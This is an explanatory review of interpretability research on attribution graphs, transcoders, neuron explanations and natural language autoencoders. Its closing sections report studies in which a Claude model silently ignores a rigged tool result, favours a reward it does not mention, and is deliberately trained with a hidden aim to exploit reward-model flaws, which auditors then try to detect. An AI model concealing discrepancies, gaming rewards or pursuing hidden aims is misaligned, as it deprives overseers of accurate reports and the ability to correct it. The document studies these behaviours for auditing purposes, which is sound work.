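*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) examines what happens to an attribution graph when the transcoder no longer fits the model. The paper creates this mismatch deliberately by editing Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, a method that changes a fact by making small edits to MLP weights. In the main example, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The paper then builds one attribution graph for the original model and one for the edited model, using the same cross-layer transcoder for both.

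The transcoder was trained to imitate the original MLPs, so it couldn't fully reproduce the edited ones. Both graphs still match their models' outputs because the error nodes contain the difference. In 20 trials with one edited fact each, the replacement score on the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. On prompts about other subjects, neither score changed much.

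The two scores can diverge like this when the error is concentrated in one place. In a chain that runs from a token through four features to the logit, with no error nodes, both scores are 1. If half of the first feature's input then comes from an error node, the replacement score drops to 0.5, because the whole path depends on that step. Completeness drops only to 0.9, because the other four steps are still fully explained. Reporting only the completeness of the edited model's graph would therefore hide most of the problem.

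When the number of edited facts rose to ten, the replacement score on edited prompts fell from 0.47 to 0.36. It stayed near 0.35 with up to 1,000 edited facts. Completeness fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

Friedman and Song also tried retraining the transcoder on the edited model, which hardly improved the scores. This is weak evidence against retraining, because they used general text from Wikipedia and stopped once the transcoder did as well as it had on the original model. Changing one fact barely affects how the model processes general text, so every run stopped at the first check, after 100 training steps.

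*Circuit-Diff* compares the two graphs to find the features that carry a fact. Features that vanished after the Eiffel Tower edit included one that responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris", and those that appeared included features for Roman mythology and for Caesar and his legions. Listing every change is almost useless, because over 500 edits, 94% of the nodes in the average edited graph counted as newly active. Friedman and Song therefore kept only features that changed more than features normally did on prompts about other subjects, which left 14%.

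To check the selection, they patched the selected features into the unedited model. Before they removed features with only small changes, patching in the top 5% of newly active nodes raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of nodes chosen by their influence in the graph. Choosing newly active nodes had no clear advantage for suppressing the old answer, and choosing by influence worked better once they had removed the features with small changes. The method therefore seems most useful for finding features that promote the new fact.

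There is also a risk of finding traces of the editing method. One feature ranked highly in 12 of 25 edits about unrelated subjects, in the layers and at the position where MEMIT makes its changes. It probably responds to the edit itself rather than to anything about Rome.

### Why the model attends where it does

Fixing the attention weights leaves a large gap in the explanation. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" and not to some other word. The likely reason is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text.

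A multiple-choice question shows the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Intervention tests can't reveal what is missing if they hold attention fixed too.

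This is a serious objection to the graphs as first published, but it isn't an objection to tracing features in general, because attention scores can also be divided among features. The score is the dot product of a query and a key, and each comes from a residual stream vector. If we write those vectors as sums of features, the score becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ)

where aᵢ and dᵢ are the activations and directions of the features at the position that is looking, bⱼ and dⱼ are those at the position it looks at, and M combines the head's query and key matrices with the fixed divisors. Every term belongs to one pair of features.

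In the Aunt Sally example, a feature for "the current word is Aunt" might have an activation of 2, and a feature at "Sally" for "the previous word was Aunt" an activation of 3. If their directions and M give a value of 1, this pair adds 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 to the score. If all the other pairs together add 0.5, this pair explains most of the total score of 6.5. The softmax compares scores across positions, and the head would not prefer "Sally" if every word had a score of 6.5, so the researcher should also check that the pair adds less at other words.

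*Circuit Tracing* suggested attributing attention to pairs like this, but warned that there are very many of them. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. The behaviour may also be spread over several heads, so no single head shows it clearly.

The follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), addresses the gap by adding sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can then ask which features direct attention, but error terms remain because an autoencoder also misses part of the residual stream, and that part enters the query and the key. Some of a head's score may therefore come from query-key pairs in which one or both members are errors.

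### What users can test with circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes attribution graphs, displays them and runs interventions. It needs only a prompt, a supported model and transcoders for that model. At its release, transcoders were available for Gemma-2 2B, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The library could not yet attribute attention patterns to features, but this was planned.

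By default, the library computes attributions for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. A user can also choose to explain the difference between two logits, for example to find out why the model ranks "Austin" above "Sacramento".

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the library with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for Gemma-2 2B, they found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state. They tested this by multiplying the activations of the Texas features by −4 and setting features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original activation. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

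The result is good evidence that these features can determine which capital the model names. But multiplying by 10 is a very strong intervention, so the experiment doesn't show how much the features contribute at their normal strength. A useful control would be to change the same number of unrelated features by the same factors. Removing the Texas features without adding the California ones would test whether they are necessary for the answer "Austin".

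Neuronpedia offers much of this on a website, with no programming required. Users can create and share graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B. For Gemma-2 2B, they can also select features in a graph and click "Steer" to change them, according to the package page *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions of the completeness and replacement scores count only the features that the user has put into groups. In the small graph above, the replacement score would fall from 0.4 to zero if the user left the only feature out of her groups, even though the model and the transcoder were unchanged. A low score on Neuronpedia can therefore mean that the transcoder is poor, or just that the user hasn't finished grouping the features.

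## Can an explanation written in words be run through the model?

The features in an attribution graph have labels such as "Texas", which a person or a language model writes after looking at the texts that activate each feature. Changing a feature in the model tests what the feature does, not whether its label is accurate. To test the label, a researcher can ask someone to predict the feature's activations from the label alone, then run the model with the predicted values.

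### Simulating a neuron from its description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 texts with a GPT-2 neuron's activation on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Given only that explanation and a text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

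OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of these, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Explanations written by people scored higher than GPT-4's.

Even a high score can hide errors that matter. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 10, and the predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.98. But if a later layer reacts whenever the neuron is above 1, the prediction causes a mistake on the third token. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 would get a perfect score even though the nonzero ones are ten times too small.

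Bills and colleagues also tried ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations into the network and measures how much the output changes. This catches both kinds of error. But it doesn't test whether anyone knows what the neuron is for, because the original weights still process the simulated value. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or count sentences, and "active on full stops" would explain it equally well in either case.

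### Rewriting one MLP in English

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace part of a whole layer with explanations. They chose the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. First they trained a transcoder for it with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at each token, and had a language model write a one-sentence explanation of each feature. They then replaced the transcoder's encoder with predictions from those sentences:

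1. Give Llama 3 8B a passage and one feature's explanation, and ask how well the explanation fits the last token, on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. Average the possible answers, weighted by the probability Llama gives each. If 0 has a probability of 0.7 and 5 has 0.3, the prediction is 1.5.
3. Calibrate the prediction.
4. Do this for all 32,768 features, keep the 32 highest values, and use the transcoder's decoder to turn them into an output for the MLP.

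For 10,000 passages, this takes about 327 million predictions, and it covers only one token per passage.

The calibration was necessary because Llama predicted high activations far too often. Quantile normalisation corrects this by rank, replacing each feature's highest predictions with its highest real activations, and so on down. A typical feature is active on about one token in 1,000, so nearly all of its predictions become zero. Paulo and Belrose were limited to 10,000 predictions per feature for the calibration, so about ten of them determine all the nonzero values of a typical feature. With 1,000 predictions, the results were much worse.

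To make the losses easier to interpret, they compared them with those of earlier versions of Pythia, saved during training:

| What replaced the MLP | Loss similar to Pythia after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% of its training data |
| Transcoder with all activations simulated | 10–15% of its training data |
| Zero vector | About the same as full simulation |
| Transcoder with simulated activations, not calibrated | Hardly any training |

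Paulo and Belrose also simulated only some of the features and left the others at their real values. The loss rose as they simulated more features. When they started with the features that had the best explanations, the result was at most slightly better than setting the same features to zero, and it was worse when they chose features at random. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

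This is a clear failure, since setting an MLP's output to zero requires no explanation of what the MLP does. The full simulation would score close to 0% on loss recovered.

The simulation did beat the zero vector when Paulo and Belrose calibrated it with the real activations from the test passages. They expect calibrating on 100,000 passages would also be enough, but this was too expensive to try. I doubt the explanations contributed much to the better result, because the calibration used information about the test passages that the explanations don't contain.

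The main problem is false alarms. Llama correctly classified about 80% of inactive features as inactive, which leaves roughly 6,500 false alarms. Even at 99%, it would wrongly activate about 330 features, ten times the number that should be active. Calibration removes most of the false alarms, but it also removes many features that Llama had correctly activated.

A related experiment by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, measured these errors separately. It used an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. From the explanations, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified 42% of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones, so it would wrongly mark about 13,000 inactive features as active. Even when the researchers told it which features were active, its predictions of their activations had a correlation of at most 0.21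 with the real values.

Errors on the most active features matter much more than errors on the rest. Keeping only the most active 20% of the features gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping all of them. But when Llama missed some of the most active ones, the divergence could exceed 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 10 nats, the probabilities of the tokens to which the original model gives high probability are too low by an average factor of about 22,000.

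A better simulator probably wouldn't help much. Llama 3.1 70B identified 44% of the active features, hardly more than the 8B model. The 8B model's score rose to 58% when it was told how reliable each explanation was. The explanations themselves therefore seem to lack most of the missing information.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A feature's label has to be right for every text the model might read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by writing a new explanation for every activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

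- The verbaliser receives one residual-stream vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and returns a vector. It has just the layers up to the one that the original vector came from, plus a learned linear map with a constant term.

The researchers scale each activation h to length 1 and train both models to minimise

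‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstructed vector. The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. A penalty stops it from moving too far from its starting point.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. After this warm-up, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the FVU, was about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, this increase, from 0.38 to 0.71, took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

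So the text preserves most of the variance, but as with sparse features, this doesn't show that it preserves what later layers use.

### Putting the rebuilt vector into the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. They changed the explanation to be about a mouse, replacing "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the original activation.

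When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the researchers counted only about half the attempts as successful, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

They also tried replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length, which tests more directly whether the explanation can stand in for the activation. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently made the older Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", for which they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had found the rhyme planning.

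Adding the difference between two reconstructions is an easier test to pass than replacing the activation, because errors common to both cancel. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the reconstruction from the original text is (3, 1), and the one from the edited text is (5, 1). Both reconstructions lose most of the second number. Adding their difference, (2, 0), to the activation gives (5, 4), which keeps the correct second number. Replacing the activation with the edited text's reconstruction gives (5, 1). The rhyme test on Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence that the word "rabbit" in the explanation corresponds to something the model uses, but not that the explanation is complete. A good control for replacement would be to insert the reconstruction from the original text and check whether the model still writes "rabbit".

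The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token of the system prompt and added the resulting difference vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

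This is better evidence that the explanation describes something that influences the choice of number. However, the researchers warn that the behaviour is brittle. It depends on small details of the prompt and on rounding differences, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Text that helps the reconstructor and misleads the reader

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter introduction to the method, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. But a false explanation can do this too.

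Suppose the model is reading about Korean history, and its activation is (0.8, 0.6). The reconstructor turns the explanation "a historical text" into (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.40. If the verbaliser adds that the text mentions King Jungjong, the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28), and the error falls to 0.13. Training rewards the addition even if the text doesn't mention the king, because his name moves the reconstructed vector towards Korean history.

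Chalnev (2026) raises this objection in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* against a very similar method that he developed independently. He points out that the verbaliser only has to write something that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and repeating the original prompt would do that very well. The verbaliser can also add its own inferences. For example, if it guesses from an activation that the text is a maths problem, it may solve the problem and report an answer that the activation didn't contain.

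Chalnev trained his version on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. After a warm-up on about 50,000 examples, the verbaliser wrote four descriptions of each activation, and training rewarded those that led to the highest cosine similarity. The similarity reached about 0.8.

As a check, he took 1,000 activations and tried to identify each one from its reconstruction. The closest activation was the right one 95.7% of the time. Yet the descriptions were often wrong. For a problem in which Alice gives away apples, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Despite an error like this, the activation can still be identified if its reconstruction is closer to it than to the other 999.

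Simple probes on the activations did better than GPT-5 reading the descriptions on every classification task:

| Property of the text, from its last token | Probe | GPT-5 reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The 50.7% for language is close to guessing and probably reflects the English training data, since another version trained on several languages reached 78.5%.

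The descriptions were worse for arithmetic. For products with two-digit answers, none of 50 descriptions contained the correct answer, and the verbaliser mostly wrote common numbers such as 10 or 12. A probe identified the first digit every time, so the activation contained at least that part of the answer. A researcher who relied on the descriptions would have wrongly concluded that the model hadn't started working out the answer.

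Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the exact wording of their verbaliser's explanations carries hidden information. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence against a hidden code. But a faithful paraphrase keeps an explanation's false claims, so the test can't show whether those claims help the reconstructor.

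Another result suggests that some of them do. Rewriting the explanations for coherence, which removed contradictory claims, reduced the FVE substantially. The researchers reasonably point out that this removes information. But at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so part of the lost information may have come from false claims.

A more direct test was to delete single claims from the explanations. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was noisy, so a reader can't reliably use the reconstructor to check whether a particular claim is true. In early runs without the warm-up, the explanations sometimes degenerated into garbled text while the FVE continued to rise, so the readable style comes from the warm-up and not from the reward.

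### How many of the claims are false?

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and truth separately. They tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released and trained their own for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged the explanations in three separate roles:

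- To measure usefulness, it answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the explanation alone. It also picked the real continuation out of ten and predicted whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
- To measure confabulation, it compared every claim in the explanation with the text and marked it as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- To measure writing quality, it counted unclear, contradictory and repetitive passages without seeing the text.

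Explanations from the released NLAs were useful to the judge, which answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time. But 76% to 93% of the claims it checked in the explanations were contradicted or unsupported.

In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the text is about somebody's real name, but it gives three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two resemble "Grizzell", so they may well help the reconstructor recover something about the spelling.

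Lek and colleagues also checked that the explanations contain more than the general topic. They paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge a question that has opposite answers for the two texts. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess. Late in training, the right explanation raised the probability of the correct answer from 50% to a geometric mean of roughly 70% or 80%. The explanation of the other text lowered the probability by more than that, so much of the measured difference between the two explanations comes from the wrong one misleading the judge.

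The percentage of false claims is also an imperfect measure of how accurately the explanations describe activations. A claim can be false about the text and still describe the activation correctly, because a model reading about a Korean dynasty may represent a king whom the text never mentions. Some texts in the classification tasks are single sentences, whereas Anthropic trained its NLAs on activations from much longer passages, and this mismatch may lead the verbaliser to invent a context. The judge also skipped claims about the model's hidden computation, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to check, because it couldn't check them against the text.

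The two teams disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues report that it rises as reconstruction improves, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and a "confabulation index".

The disagreement is smaller than those correlations suggest. Half of the index measures writing defects, which at least roughly doubled during training, while the share of false claims rose by at most 11 percentage points. Two quantities that both increase during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The final rates of false claims were around 80%, so most of the confabulation must already have been present after the warm-up. This makes sense, because the warm-up teaches the verbaliser to write detailed summaries of a text from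 a single vector.

Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although their explanations differed in plausibility. On this evidence, a good reconstruction score does not establish whether the explanation is true.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call Flow-NLA. They argue that the usual reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The one-word explanation "horizontal" rules out the last two, but this doesn't help a reconstructor that must output a single vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages to 2, the same as without the explanation.

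Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), the original could easily have been (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the word "horizontal" now helps distinguish them. The reward adds up the explanation's benefit over many noise levels.

| Model | Training | Classification questions correct | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects per explanation |
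|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual reward | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

This is an improvement with almost no loss of usefulness, but most claims are still false or unsupported. Flow-NLA also doesn't reward truth directly, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported claims. They left the source text out of the reward because including it might teach the verbaliser to describe things that aren't in the activation. They also caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

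Chalnev writes that he has no good solution. He wants to try a reconstructor that isn't a copy of the same model, so that guessing the original text helps less. He also suggests continuing to train the verbaliser on questions with known answers during the reconstruction stage.

### How the developers use the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that single claims are unreliable. They advise reading for themes, which are right more often than names or quotations, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They treat the result as a hypothesis to test by other methods.

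In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem and that the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result.

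Nobody can directly check some claims, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers compare explanations under different conditions. The explanations mentioned a test more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and tended to mention one less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. These comparisons support using the explanations to detect changes, but not to measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On a blackmail evaluation, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but the explanations at neighbouring tokens didn't mention this.

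The researchers also let AI agents use an NLA to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those flaws. Agents with an NLA could discover the aim without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Some of the NLA's explanations named the fictional study described in the invented documents, even though the NLA's own training text didn't contain those documents.

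This makes NLAs useful for audits, but it is weaker evidence that the information was in the activations. The researchers point out that the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the documents. A loosely related activation could therefore have been enough to make it mention the study. To test this, they could give the same verbaliser activations from a version of Haiku 3.5 that was never trained on the documents, and count how often it still mentions the study.
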